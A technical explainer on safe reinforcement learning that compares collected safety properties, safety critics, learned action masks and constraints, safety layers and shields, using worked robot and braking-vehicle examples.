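The robot drives along a passage and meets a pillar. Input x₀ is the robot's position across the passage, from 0 at the left wall to 1 at the right wall, and x₁ is the pillar's position on the same scale. If the pillar is slightly to the robot's right, swerving right hits it and swerving left is safe. If the pillar is slightly to the left, the reverse is true. Suppose the robot has four collisions in one episode, and CROP puts a box of width 0.05 around each:

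| Action that failed | x₀ (robot) | x₁ (pillar) | Box for x₀ | Box for x₁ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| right | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.25 to 0.30 | 0.35 to 0.40 |
| right | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.65 to 0.70 | 0.75 to 0.80 |
| left | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.35 to 0.40 | 0.25 to 0.30 |
| left | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.65 to 0.70 |

All four properties are correct. None of their intervals lies inside the potentially unsafe range ψ (0 to 0.09), so CROP's similarity rule merges the two properties for each action:

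| Merged property | x₀ (robot) | x₁ (pillar) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| not right | 0.25 to 0.70 | 0.35 to 0.80 |
| not left | 0.35 to 0.80 | 0.25 to 0.70 |

The merged boxes overlap wherever both positions are between 0.35 and 0.70, which is 60% of each box. If the robot is at 0.5 and the pillar at 0.6, swerving left is safe, but the list forbids both actions.

Even a policy that always swerves the right way now receives a penalty, because it breaks each merged property in about 30% of that property's region. Treating the forbidden actions as a set raises the estimate to 60%, because every state in the overlap then counts as a violation whatever the policy does. The policy can lower this part of the penalty only by learning to stay out of the region, perhaps by avoiding passages with pillars altogether.

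The cause is that the correct rule compares two inputs. The boundary between "go left" and "go right" is the diagonal x₀ = x₁, and a box's sides are parallel to the axes. Small boxes can follow the diagonal in steps, but one large box has to cross it. CROP compares a new property only with others that forbid the same action, so it cannot detect the conflict.

As a simple safeguard, the program could compare a merged box with the boxes for all the other actions before storing it. Boxes share a state if their intervals overlap on every input, so the test is quick. If the combined properties would forbid every action in some state, the program could keep the smaller boxes. ε-retrain's similarity rule would also keep the four boxes separate, because their bounds differ by 0.4.

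A conflict doesn't always mean the merge was wrong, since every action may really be unsafe in the overlap. Telling the two cases apart requires more experience or a designer's knowledge.

Smaller boxes don't remove the problem completely. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* also groups states into boxes, which have a minimum size. If two unsafe regions are closer together than this size, the method may keep treating a small safe region between them as unsafe, even if the agent visits a state there that would show the difference.

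### Continuous actions

When an action is a steering angle or a motor force, U(s) is a set of numbers, and it can consist of several separate ranges. Suppose a robot can steer anywhere from −1 (hard left) to 1 (hard right) and approaches two posts. Steering between −0.6 and −0.3 hits the left post, and steering between 0.2 and 0.5 hits the right one:

U(s) = [−0.6, −0.3] ∪ [0.2, 0.5]

The robot can pass between the posts or go around either side. As before, the chosen action must lie outside U(s), and a verifier can search each range separately. Combining the two ranges into one from −0.6 to 0.5 would wrongly forbid the gap between the posts.

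The average of two safe actions may be unsafe. Steering at −0.8 goes around the left post and steering at 0 goes through the gap, but steering at −0.4 hits the post. Many policies for continuous actions output a single average action and explore by adding random noise to it, so training that rewards both routes may pull the average to a value between the two safe ones.

The learner also learns less from each collision than it does with six separate actions. For their simulated drone, Marchesini and colleagues banned actions similar to the one that had failed, "up to decimal precision". If this means a band 0.1 wide, banning both ranges in the example takes at least six collisions. The number grows quickly with the number of commands. With four motor commands and an unsafe range 0.3 wide in each, banning every unsafe combination takes at least 3⁴ = 81 collisions.

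A policy can also avoid such a band and still be unsafe. If the list forbids steering between 0.30 and 0.40, a policy that changes its steering from 0.39 to 0.41 satisfies the property, but the robot still hits the right post.

A designer who knows the machine can write the full ranges directly. In the same 2025 work on graded safety, Marzari and colleagues did this for a simulated robot that follows a person. When the person walks towards the robot, the robot should back away quickly without turning. They classed backing away slowly while turning as tolerable, and anything outside both sets of speed limits as unsafe. They then disturbed the robot's camera images. Its speeds stayed in the tolerable range when they added a bright patch or slight noise, but became unsafe when they randomly blacked out pixels. The ranges covered a few situations chosen from recorded runs, and people set all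 the limits by hand.

### How often such states occur

The most direct evidence comes from the 2023 study that raised the problem. Marchesini and colleagues generated new properties during training, and the average number of properties matching an unsafe state grew over time. They concluded that the robot was meeting rare cases in which it had to avoid more than one action.

This is plausible, because a robot that has learned to avoid simple collisions will mostly have difficult ones left. But the count is of matching properties, and two of them can forbid the same action. For example, if the robot drives forward into a wall, the hand-written forward rule and the new property may both match the state and forbid going forward.

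The strength of the evidence depends on whether the program kept all the generated properties or used only the newest one. If it kept them all, the count would grow because the list got longer. If it used only the newest, growth would mean that more of the hand-written regions were overlapping. The rules for those regions forbid different actions, so this would support the paper's explanation. Counting the distinct forbidden actions in each state would have avoided this ambiguity.

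Marzari and colleagues found a similar rise with CROP and attributed it to borderline cases that are hard to cover with hand-written properties. Their count includes only properties that match both the state and the action of a collision. Those properties all forbid the same action, so the rise doesn't measure how many other actions were unsafe.

Marchesini and colleagues called hand-written properties "still crucial" because of states with more than one action to avoid. Their rules do help in the corner, where the regions for "obstacle in front" and "obstacle on the left" overlap, so the robot has rules against both actions before its first collision. But CROP performed at least as well overall without hand-written rules. States with several unsafe actions may have been rare in those rooms, or the robot may have learned to stay out of them, but averages over whole training runs don't show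 which.

Later work in this line doesn't separately test states with several unsafe actions. Marzari's 2026 list of the method's limitations covers image inputs and the lack of guarantees during training, but no longer mentions these states. CROP had not solved the problem, since each new property still forbids only the action that failed. The example in the 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues also forbids a single action. The survey's open challenges include policies with memory, teams of agents and rare events, but not learning a set of unsafe actions.

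A direct test would be fairly easy in a simulator that can restore a saved state. After each collision, the program could return to the state just before it, try each of the six actions once and record which cause harm. This would give U(s) exactly for immediate collisions if the obstacles are fixed, but each action would need several trials if they move. The results would show how often a collected property leaves out other unsafe actions, and whether the policy tends to choose one of those next.

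## Learning to judge every available action

A collected property forbids only the action that failed. An alternative is to train a function that scores the danger of every action in a state. The robot can then rule out several actions at once, including some it has never tried there.

### Safety critics

In reinforcement learning, a critic is a network that predicts the consequences of an action, usually the future reward. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained an additional critic to predict harm. This safety critic takes a state and an action and estimates the probability of a later failure, including one many steps after the mistake.

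The designer provides an indicator I(s), which is 1 if s is a failure, such as a fallen robot, and 0 otherwise. The critic learns from the rule

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[ Q(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the policy's action there and γ is again a discount factor. In a failure state, Q is 1. In any other state, the risk of an action is the average risk at the next step, slightly reduced. Each update moves the network's estimate towards the right-hand side, so a fall first raises the risk of the last action and then, over many updates, the risk of the actions that led up to it. The critic can therefore trace a collision back to the real mistake, even when a late swerve came after it.

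The agent then sets the probability of every action with an estimated risk above a threshold ε to zero and rescales the other probabilities.

The estimate depends on how the agent behaves after the action. If the critic learns from a poor early policy, it rates even safe actions as dangerous, because unsafe actions usually followed them. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore trained the critic on runs in which it was already blocking risky actions.

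Each agent first practised on an easier task, where failures were acceptable, and the critic then stayed in place while the agent learned a harder one. In a simulated walk past two lava pits, the agent fell into one 1% of the time during the second phase. A four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 metres per second learned to run at 0.4 and fell about 5% of the time, roughly a third as often as with ordinary training. A robot hand learning to rotate a cube dropped it less often with this method than with any other, but ordinary training produced better rotations.

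Srinivasan and colleagues also proved that every policy during the second phase stays within the risk threshold, under four assumptions:

- The critic's estimates are exact.
- The practice data covers every state and action that comes up later.
- Every safe state has at least one safe action.
- If a step can lead to failure at all, it does so with a probability above ε.

They made these assumptions only for the proof, not for the experiments.

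### What the threshold means

With a threshold of 0.05, the agent took the long way round the lava pits, while with a threshold of 0.2 it walked straight between them. A designer can therefore set the acceptable level of risk by choosing the threshold.

However, the discount factor lowers the score of more distant failures, so the score isn't a pure probability. With γ = 0.9, a certain failure 29 steps ahead scores 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047, just below a threshold of 0.05. The score rises as the failure gets closer, so the agent will eventually block the actions leading to it, but by then the failure may be unavoidable. Srinivasan and colleagues tuned the discount factor and the threshold during the practice phase, because trying different values on the real task would be unsafe.

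### Three actions in a corner

Consider again the three-action robot that keeps rolling while it turns, in a corner with one wall in front and another on its left. With invented numbers and a threshold of 0.1, its estimates might be:

| Action | Policy's probability | Estimated risk, all actions tried | Estimated risk, left never tried |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| forward | 50% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| left | 30% | 0.90 | 0.06 |
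| right | 20% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Without a threshold, the robot has an 80% chance of hitting a wall. If it has tried all three actions, the threshold removes both forward and left, so the robot turns right.

If the robot has never turned left here, the network estimates the risk from left turns elsewhere. If most of those were in open space, the estimate may be as low as 0.06. The left turn then meets the threshold and is allowed, and after rescaling, the robot turns left with a probability of 60%. By removing the action known to be bad, the mask has doubled the probability of the untested one. A penalty on a single action has the same side effect.

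The guess can also be right. If the robot has hit walls on its left in other rooms, the network may give left a high risk in this corner before the first collision. A property collected for going forward cannot identify the risk of going left.

A risk estimate that is too low leads to a collision, which provides the data to correct it, but an estimate that is too high can last much longer. Suppose the robot is in an open room and the critic wrongly estimates the risk of turning right at 0.3. The robot can still go forward, so it never turns right and never learns that turning right is safe. During practice, Srinivasan and colleagues chose actions just below the threshold to learn where the boundary was, but the robot would still not try an action rated 0.3, because that is above the threshold.

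*On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) showed that a learned constraint for a given policy needs to exclude only a critical subset of the actions that would cause failure, so some errors are harmless. For example, the wrong estimate for left would not matter if the policy never turned left in corners. This is hard to rely on during training, because the policy keeps changing and the mask itself pushes it towards other actions.

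### Safety critics in 2026

Recent safety critics can handle much more complicated machines. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, trained one for a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that has to walk without any part of its body entering a protected area, such as the space around a person. Their critic predicts the worst harm that will occur, instead of the probability of harm:

Q(s, a) = max{ h(s), min over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }

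Here h(s) measures how far the robot reaches into the protected area and is negative while the robot stays outside. An action is acceptable if Q is at most 0, usually with a small margin. Because of the minimum, the critic scores an action by the best possible behaviour afterwards, so a poor policy doesn't make a safe action look dangerous. But the designer has to provide a graded measure of harm instead of a yes-or-no signal.

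Because the robot can't calculate the minimum over infinitely many actions, a "backup actor" network learns to propose the least harmful one. Another network, the filter, learns to change the policy's action as little as possible while keeping Q acceptable. PPO trains the policy on the task reward alone.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with a filter designed by hand, which treats the robot as a simple object that moves at exactly the commanded speed. They tested each method on 4,096 walks:

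| Method | Safe walks | Average return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no filter | 80.37% | 2,428 |
| hand-designed filter, most cautious setting | 99.95% | 2,094 |
| hand-designed filter, a less cautious setting | 99.71% | 2,362 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 |

FAITH kept 97% of the unfiltered return and had about 2 unsafe walks. The hand-designed filter had about 12, with nearly the same return, so a designer who understands the robot's basic motion can still do almost as well on this task. But that filter needs the right setting, and its simple model suits walking better than many other tasks.

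The experiments also show how much a critic depends on its data. During training, the backup actor sometimes takes control so that the critic can learn from the results of cautious actions. Zhang and colleagues also trained without this step. On a simple task, in which the agent controls the acceleration of an object moving along a line, the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to an average of 84%, with very large differences between the three training runs. On a simulated driving task, it fell from 100% to 98%.

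The balance between safety and small corrections matters just as much. When they cut the maximum weight on safety to a quarter, almost no episodes on the line were safe, although half the weight was nearly as good as the full weight. They also demonstrated the policy on a physical humanoid but didn't measure how often it failed.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) replace the discounted future with a fixed window of H steps. Their critic predicts whether a four-legged robot will get through the window without a failure. Each recorded step gets the label 1 if no failure follows within the window and 0 if one does, and earlier failures count more. The designer therefore chooses a length of time, which is easier to interpret than a discount factor.

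They found that a window of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and often too cautious on unfamiliar ground, which reduced the return and sometimes the success rate. With the 25-step window, the simulated robot handled pushes and random errors in its actions better than one trained with plain PPO or with a learned filter that looks only one step ahead.

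To compensate for the shortage of data on failures, they train several critics and rely on the most pessimistic ones. They also store unsafe examples separately and keep reusing them, because a good policy rarely fails and the critic would otherwise lose its ability to recognize failures. Excessive caution is still an active research problem, and *Safe But Not Sorry* (2026) tries to reduce it by adjusting the critic according to its uncertainty.

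### Learned action masks

An action mask marks each action in a finite set as allowed or blocked. A safety critic with a threshold produces such a mask, but fixed rules or a separate learned model can also produce one.

In *Reinforcement Learning With Imperfect Safety Constraints*, Ro, Lüttgen and Wolter (2022) started with a designer's safety monitor that missed some dangerous states, which they call "hidden unsafe states". For example, a monitor that only checks whether a pendulum is close to upright would miss a pendulum that is upright but swinging too fast to stop.

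The Safety Estimator learns from the monitor's output using a modified Bellman equation. Safety critics also use this type of rule, which passes information backwards in time. If a state that the monitor marks as safe keeps leading to flagged states, the estimated danger of the earlier state rises. The estimator then blocks the actions that it rates as unsafe.

On a simulated pendulum, this reduced the number of safety violations by 37%, and the controller learned faster. The result shows that a learner can improve on an incomplete set of rules, although most of the violations remained. The controller also had only two actions, a push of 2 newtons to the left or to the right. Blocking both would leave it with none, so the experiment doesn't test a state where two actions are unsafe and a third is safe.

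Ro and colleagues left open how to ensure that the estimator covers every state that is actually unsafe. They also wanted to update the monitor with what the estimator had learned, which would turn some of its estimates back into explicit rules.

Learning which states are risky is easier than learning which actions are. In *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024) trained a classifier to recognise states from which an agent might hit a moving obstacle within two steps. After 4,000 practice episodes on a small grid, it was 92% accurate. But classifying a state as risky doesn't identify which action to avoid, so the agent had to switch to a safe policy that the designers had written in advance.

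People still write many masks by hand. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that most earlier studies either didn't involve driving or used fixed rules that didn't depend on the agent's current state. One study that was an exception predicted where other cars could be and blocked lane changes into those areas, which prevented all collisions on a set of recorded motorway traffic.

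*Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) reports that hand-written masks helped most early in training, when the policy still had to learn the basic rules. Masks that enforced overly strict rules of thumb prevented training from reaching the best policy. A learned mask that is too cautious should cause the same problem, and nobody could read the rule that caused it.

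### Learned constraints on continuous actions

A mask cannot list every possible steering angle or motor force. Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018), in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, instead trained a network to draw boundaries between safe and unsafe actions. For each state, it outputs a few constraints of the form

g · x ≤ h

where x is the action, g is a direction of length 1 and h is a limit. An action is allowed only if it satisfies all the constraints. If the policy proposes one that doesn't, the program replaces it with the closest allowed action.

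The network learns from actions labelled safe or unsafe. A safe action should satisfy every constraint, so its error is the largest amount by which it breaks any of them. An unsafe action only has to break one, so its error is the smallest amount by which it satisfies any of them, or zero if it breaks one.

In the corner, the network might limit each step to 0.02 forward and 0.01 to the left. Suppose a step of 0.01 forward and 0.03 to the right still hits the front wall. It satisfies the forward limit by 0.01 and the left limit by 0.04, so the error is the smaller margin, 0.01, and training tightens the forward limit. This one collision rules out a range of forward steps, whatever their sideways component.

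Linear constraints work well for walls, but they can't describe every unsafe set. If two actions satisfy a linear constraint, so does every action between them. In the earlier example with two posts, −0.8 and 0 are safe steering angles but −0.4 isn't, so no set of linear constraints can classify all three correctly. The network has to either exclude one of the safe routes or allow the collision.

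To get the labels, Pham and colleagues train a second policy whose only goal is to survive. They return the simulator to a state that followed a doubtful action and let this recovery policy take over. If it survives for a set number of steps, the action counts as safe. If it fails in several attempts, the action counts as unsafe. This assigns blame more accurately than always choosing the last action, because accelerating can count as the mistake even if the crash comes much later. But a recovery policy that hasn't yet learned to brake will fail in states that a better one could escape, and the constraints will then be too strict.

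The network could also learn constraints that contradict each other, such as x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 2. Pham and colleagues prevent this by making every constraint allow the same point and some space around it. The constraints therefore always allow the robot at least one action, even in a state where every action is unsafe.

Their first experiment used a simple maze and 23,222 labelled actions, 7,228 safe and 15,994 unsafe. The constraints raised the agent's reward at both the start and end of training. However, the unsafe examples included the reverse of moves a person had made towards the goal. Going back is usually harmless, so these constraints also contained hints about how to solve the maze. Safety alone may therefore not explain the higher reward.

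Pham and colleagues then learned the constraints from scratch, at the same time as the policy, in rooms with random obstacles. The clearest benefit came when the policy received only the positions of the agent and the goal, while the constraint network also received the distances to obstacles. The policy could then learn mainly how to reach the goal. They measured reward, which included a penalty for failing, but didn't report collisions separately.

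### The safety layer

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, use measurements that change smoothly, such as a temperature or the distance to a wall. Each measurement c has a limit C that it must not exceed (for distances, the signs are reversed). A small network g learns how the action changes the measurement over one step:

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a

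The network g can depend on the state in complicated ways, but the effect of the action a is linear. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and actual measurements, using data from random actions.

If the policy's action would take the measurement over its limit, the safety layer makes the smallest change that prevents this:

λ = max( 0, (g · a + c − C) / (g · g) )

new action = a − λ·g

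The numerator is the amount by which the measurement would exceed its limit. If this amount is negative, λ is 0 and the action stays the same. The calculation takes only a few lines of code.

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks, two with a ball and two with a spaceship. In ten training runs on each task, the agent never broke a limit. When they replaced the layer with a penalty near the walls, the same algorithm failed in a significant share of episodes at all six penalty distances they tried.

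The count of zero violations excludes the 1,000 episodes of random actions used to train the model g, which could end in violations. The designers also set the limits slightly inside the real walls, so that an object with momentum had room to slow down. Choosing this margin took the same kind of knowledge as choosing the 0.05 in the robot's forward rule.

A lower prediction error didn't always make the layer safer. When each episode of random data repeated a single action, g became more accurate on similar data but worked less well in the safety layer than when the action changed at every step. To correct an action, the layer needs accurate predictions of what other actions would do in the same situation.

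#### When two limits apply

The formula handles only one limit at a time. With several, the program calculates λ for each and corrects only for the largest. Suppose the robot in the corner can safely move at 0.2 to the left and 0.2 forward, but the policy proposes 1.0 and 0.8:

| | Speed to the left | Speed forward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| safe limit | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| policy's proposal | 1.0 | 0.8 |
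| after the formula | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| after correcting for both limits | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If each component of g has size 1, λ is 0.8 for the left wall and 0.6 for the front wall. The program corrects only the movement to the left, so the robot drives into the front wall.

Applying the formula a second time would solve this case, because the walls meet at a right angle. In a sharper corner, moving away from one wall can push the robot towards the other, so solving the case may take many repetitions.

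Dalal and colleagues argue that usually only one obstacle is closest, and they saw no problems near corners. But in the three-dimensional ball task, the target stayed at least 0.2 from every wall, and the layer only began correcting actions within 0.1 of a wall, so the ball rarely needed to enter a corner. The spaceship's diamond-shaped arena was probably a better test, but the results don't show how often two limits applied there at once.

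They suggest two other solutions. The program can try every combination of limits that might apply, which is quick if there are few. With four walls and at most two active at once, there are six pairs. Alternatively, the designer can combine several distances into one measurement, the distance to the nearest wall. This worked about as well as separate limits on their simplest task, but there the ball moved along a line between two opposite walls, so it could never be close to both.

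In a real corner, the combined measurement, which is the distance to the nearest wall, doesn't fit a linear model. If both walls are equally close, moving towards either one reduces this distance, but moving away from only one leaves it unchanged. A linear model has to predict that opposite moves change the distance by equal amounts, with opposite signs.

Ju and colleagues use a similar formula with their safety critic. The critic's single score covers every hazard, so there is only one constraint to satisfy. They also reduce the correction when the critics disagree. This is questionable for actions the robot has never tried, because the correction is weakest where the estimates are least reliable. Relying on the most pessimistic critics partly makes up for this.

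### Training a policy behind a filter

Correcting actions during training also changes what the policy learns. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) shows that this doesn't have to reduce performance. If the filter is correct and intervenes as little as possible, the best policy trained and used with it eventually performs as well as the best safe policy.

Training may still fail to find that policy. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a run on a pole-balancing task in which the filter changed 55% of all possible actions into the same one. Those actions had identical results, so the rewards did not distinguish between them and the agent stopped improving. The paper solved this by adding a penalty that grew with the distance between the proposed action and the allowed ones, and by training the reward critic on the proposed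 actions. No runs then stalled, compared with one in ten when the critic was trained on the corrected actions.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends instead that the critic learn from the action the agent actually carried out. The right choice probably depends on the critic's purpose. A safety critic must learn which action caused the outcome, so it needs the corrected action. A policy that always acts through the filter must learn what happens when it proposes a particular action. Pham and colleagues already made this distinction, training the policy on proposed actions and the constraints on corrected ones.

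### Scores compared with explicit rules

The four methods leave different parts of the work to the designer:

| Task-level knowledge | Safety critic (Srinivasan and colleagues) | Learned mask (Ro and colleagues) | Learned constraints (Pham and colleagues) | Safety layer (Dalal and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| what counts as harm | supplied | supplied, but may be incomplete | supplied | supplied as measurements with limits |
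| which inputs matter | learned | mostly learned | learned | partly supplied by the choice of measurements |
| size of the dangerous region | learned, after choosing a threshold | partly supplied by the monitor | learned, after choosing a recovery time | margin supplied |
| which action is to blame | learned | learned | learned through recovery attempts | assumed to be the current one |
| how the world responds | learned | learned | learned | learned for one step |
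| safe alternative | learned | learned | learned | calculated from the model |

All of these methods still need a definition of harm. They can learn most of the rest from experience, but that experience has to include failures or at least near-failures.

Scores avoid several of the problems with collected properties. There are no separate rules to dilute a penalty. A network can also learn which way to swerve around a pillar, whereas merged boxes would forbid swerving either way. Similar steering angles get similar scores, so the robot doesn't have to collide once in every narrow band of angles to learn which are unsafe. A critic also lasts from one episode to the next, unlike CROP's list.

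However, a wrong score is much harder to find than a wrong rule. If a merged property forbids driving forward in an empty room, an engineer can see this from its intervals. A critic with the same error is a large set of weights, so the engineer would have to test it in an empty room to notice.

Hand-written properties could help with this, because a safety critic is a neural network and a verifier could check it against them. For the forward rule, the verifier could check whether the critic assigns a risk above the threshold to going forward everywhere in the rule's region. If the check fails, the counterexample is a state where the robot needs more data. This would test the critic only in regions that someone has described, but those could include corners with several unsafe actions.

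It is still unclear which approach leads to fewer collisions. The 2026 studies of FAITH and the fixed-window critic compare these methods with penalties, constrained training or other filters, but not with collected properties.

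## States where no action is safe

A critic, a mask or a list of properties can steer the policy away from several unsafe actions as long as at least one safe action remains. In some states, the set of unsafe actions U(s) contains every action, so the policy breaks a rule whatever it does, and a verifier would find a violation in any network. The only solution is to stay out of such states, so the rules have to constrain earlier decisions.

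A dead end is a state from which harm follows, immediately or several steps later, whatever the agent does. U(s) must therefore include actions that can lead to a dead end as well as those that cause immediate harm. A state is then a dead end exactly when U(s) contains every action.

### A vehicle that brakes too late

Suppose a vehicle drives straight at a wall. Its distance from the wall is d and its speed is v, both whole numbers. At each step it lowers its speed by 1, keeps it, or raises it by 1, and then moves forward by its new speed. Stopping exactly at the wall is safe, but passing it is a collision.

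A vehicle that brakes at every step travels (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 before it stops. This is the shortest possible stopping distance, so a state is safe exactly when d is at least v(v − 1)/2. At speed 4, for example, the vehicle needs a distance of 6.

At d = 0 and v = 2, even braking causes a collision, because the vehicle slows to 1 and still moves forward by 1. It could have reached that state as follows:

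| Distance | Speed | Distance needed to stop | Action | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 4 | 6 | keep speed | moves 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | brake | moves 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | brake | moves 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | brake | hits the wall |

The mistake was keeping the speed at 4 in the first step. After that, the vehicle took the best available action three times but still crashed.

A method that marks the last action before a collision as unsafe, such as CROP, would record "do not brake" at d = 0, v = 2. Braking there leads to a collision, but the other two actions lead to harder ones. The rule can also cause avoidable collisions in neighbouring states. CROP's boxes extend downwards from the recorded state, so a box of width 1 would include d = 0, v = 1, where only braking to a standstill avoids the wall.

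A plain collision penalty is less prone to this error because it also lowers the return that PPO predicts for earlier states, so the vehicle may learn to slow down in time. A collected property has no such effect on earlier steps.

### Working backwards

If we know how the world responds to each action, we can compute the largest set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever:

1. Start with all the states in which no harm has occurred.
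2. Remove every state that has no action certain to stay in the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

In symbols, W₀ is the set of harmless states, and

Wₖ₊₁ = { s in Wₖ : for some action a, every possible next state is in Wₖ }

For the vehicle, with a top speed of 5, the table shows the smallest distance that remains in the set at each speed.

| Round | v = 0 | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 3 | v = 4 | v = 5 |
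| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

Round 1 removes the states in which even braking hits the wall on the next step. Round 2 removes those in which even braking leads to a state that round 1 removed, and so on. Round 5 removes nothing, and the final numbers equal v(v − 1)/2.

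This procedure never removes a state by mistake. Suppose each state in a set of harmless states has an action that stays in the set. All these states are present at the start, and every round keeps them all, because each state's action still leads only to states that are present. If the number of states is finite, the procedure also ends, because every round before the last removes at least one state.

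Control theorists call the result the largest control-invariant set. *Shield Synthesis* (2015) calls it the winning region, a term from game theory. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) describes ensuring safe behaviour from states outside this set as "hopeless".

The set also shows which action caused the collision. If the vehicle chooses a new speed w, it ends up at distance d − w with speed w, and it can still stop only if d − w is at least w(w − 1)/2. The choice is therefore safe exactly when d is at least w(w + 1)/2. At d = 9, a speed of 3 is safe because it needs a distance of 6, but a speed of 4 is unsafe because it needs 10. Backward computation therefore traces the collision to the choice, three steps earlier, to keep the speed at 4.

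We can write this as an ordinary safety property: if the speed is 4 and the distance is between 6 and 9, the agent must not keep its speed or accelerate. A verifier could check this property one decision at a time, even though it prevents a collision several steps later. But each speed needs its own interval of distances, so one large box would not be enough.

### Shields

A shield applies this result while the agent acts. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) proposed building one automatically from a formal specification of what the agent must never do. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or check the action the agent has chosen and replace it if it would break the specification.

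*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) builds both versions from the most permissive winning strategy, which allows every action that stays in the winning region. At d = 9, v = 4, such a shield would block both accelerating and keeping the same speed, leaving only braking. At d = 12, it would also allow the vehicle to keep its speed. In a dead end, it would allow no actions, but an agent that starts in the winning region and obeys the shield never reaches one.

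This guarantee also covers training, whereas the penalty for a collected property starts only after a collision. However, the guarantee requires someone to supply the dynamics, meaning how the world responds to each action.

If an action can have several outcomes, the shield has to account for all of them. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) describes this as a game against the environment, in which the shield allows the actions that keep the agent safe forever, whatever strategy the environment follows. Suppose the road is icy and the vehicle may slide one extra unit each time it moves. Stopping from speed 4 takes three moves, so the vehicle may need a distance of 9 instead of 6.

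### Allowing a small risk

Preparing for the worst case can be too cautious when the worst case is unlikely. If each slide on the icy road has a probability of 10%, independently of the others, a vehicle at speed 4 that brakes at every step has the following risk:

| Distance | Number of slides that cause a collision | Probability of collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | none needed | 100% |
| 6 | at least 1 of 3 | 27.1% |
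| 7 | at least 2 of 3 | 2.8% |
| 8 | all 3 | 0.1% |
| 9 | not possible | 0% |

A shield designed for the worst case treats a distance of 8 the same as a distance of 5, although the risk at 8 is a thousand times smaller.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use these probabilities directly. For every state, they compute β(s), the smallest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state that any policy can achieve. It is 1 in an unsafe state, and elsewhere

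β(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a)·β(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states. Starting with 0 for all the other states and applying this formula repeatedly approaches the answer from below, so stopping early would understate the risk. They therefore use a variant that also produces an upper bound, and build the shield from that.

The agent starts each episode with a risk budget, such as 5%. When it acts, it also decides how much risk it may still take in each possible next state. The probability-weighted average of these amounts must not exceed the current budget, and each must be at least β for that state.

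Suppose the vehicle is at d = 7, v = 4 with a budget of 5%, and it brakes. It has a 90% chance of reaching d = 4, v = 3, where the smallest possible risk is 1%, and a 10% chance of sliding to d = 3, v = 3, where the smallest possible risk is 19%. It therefore has to reserve 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 19% = 2.8%. It can use the remaining 2.2 percentage points to drive a little less cautiously, for example by raising its budget at d = 4 to about 3.4%.

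Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that every policy trained this way keeps the probability of reaching an unsafe state within the budget, both during and after training. If β is exact, the best shielded policy is as good as the best safe policy without a shield. The limit applies to each episode, so a budget of 1% permits about ten failures in a thousand training episodes.

They tested budgets from 0.1% to 5% on small grid worlds, a data-streaming task and a version of Pac-Man. Shielded PPO stayed within its budget throughout. Constrained methods also seemed to learn the limit, but none earned a good reward on every task. Shielded PPO learned only slightly more slowly than plain PPO, except when crossing a bridge over lava, where the direct route was too risky and finding the safe one took much longer.

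The earlier paper *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) raised the concern that a shield may restrict exploration and so lead to worse policies. It argued that accepting a small short-term risk can reduce long-term risk. In its tests on Pac-Man and warehouse robots, however, the shielded agents did better than the unshielded ones and broke fewer rules.

### Learning dead ends from experience

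Most shields assume that the safety-relevant dynamics are known. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) drops that assumption. The agent acts in episodes of H steps. Each state s has an unknown cost c(s), which the agent observes with random noise, and a state is unsafe if its cost is above a threshold τ.

They also define potentially unsafe states, which look harmless but can lead to harm whatever the agent does. If D_h is the set of states to avoid at step h, then D_H contains the unsafe states, and for earlier steps

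D_h = D_{h+1} ∪ { s : every action has some possible next state in D_{h+1} }

This is the backward computation again, starting from the end of the episode. An action is safe at step h if none of its possible next states is in D_{h+1}.

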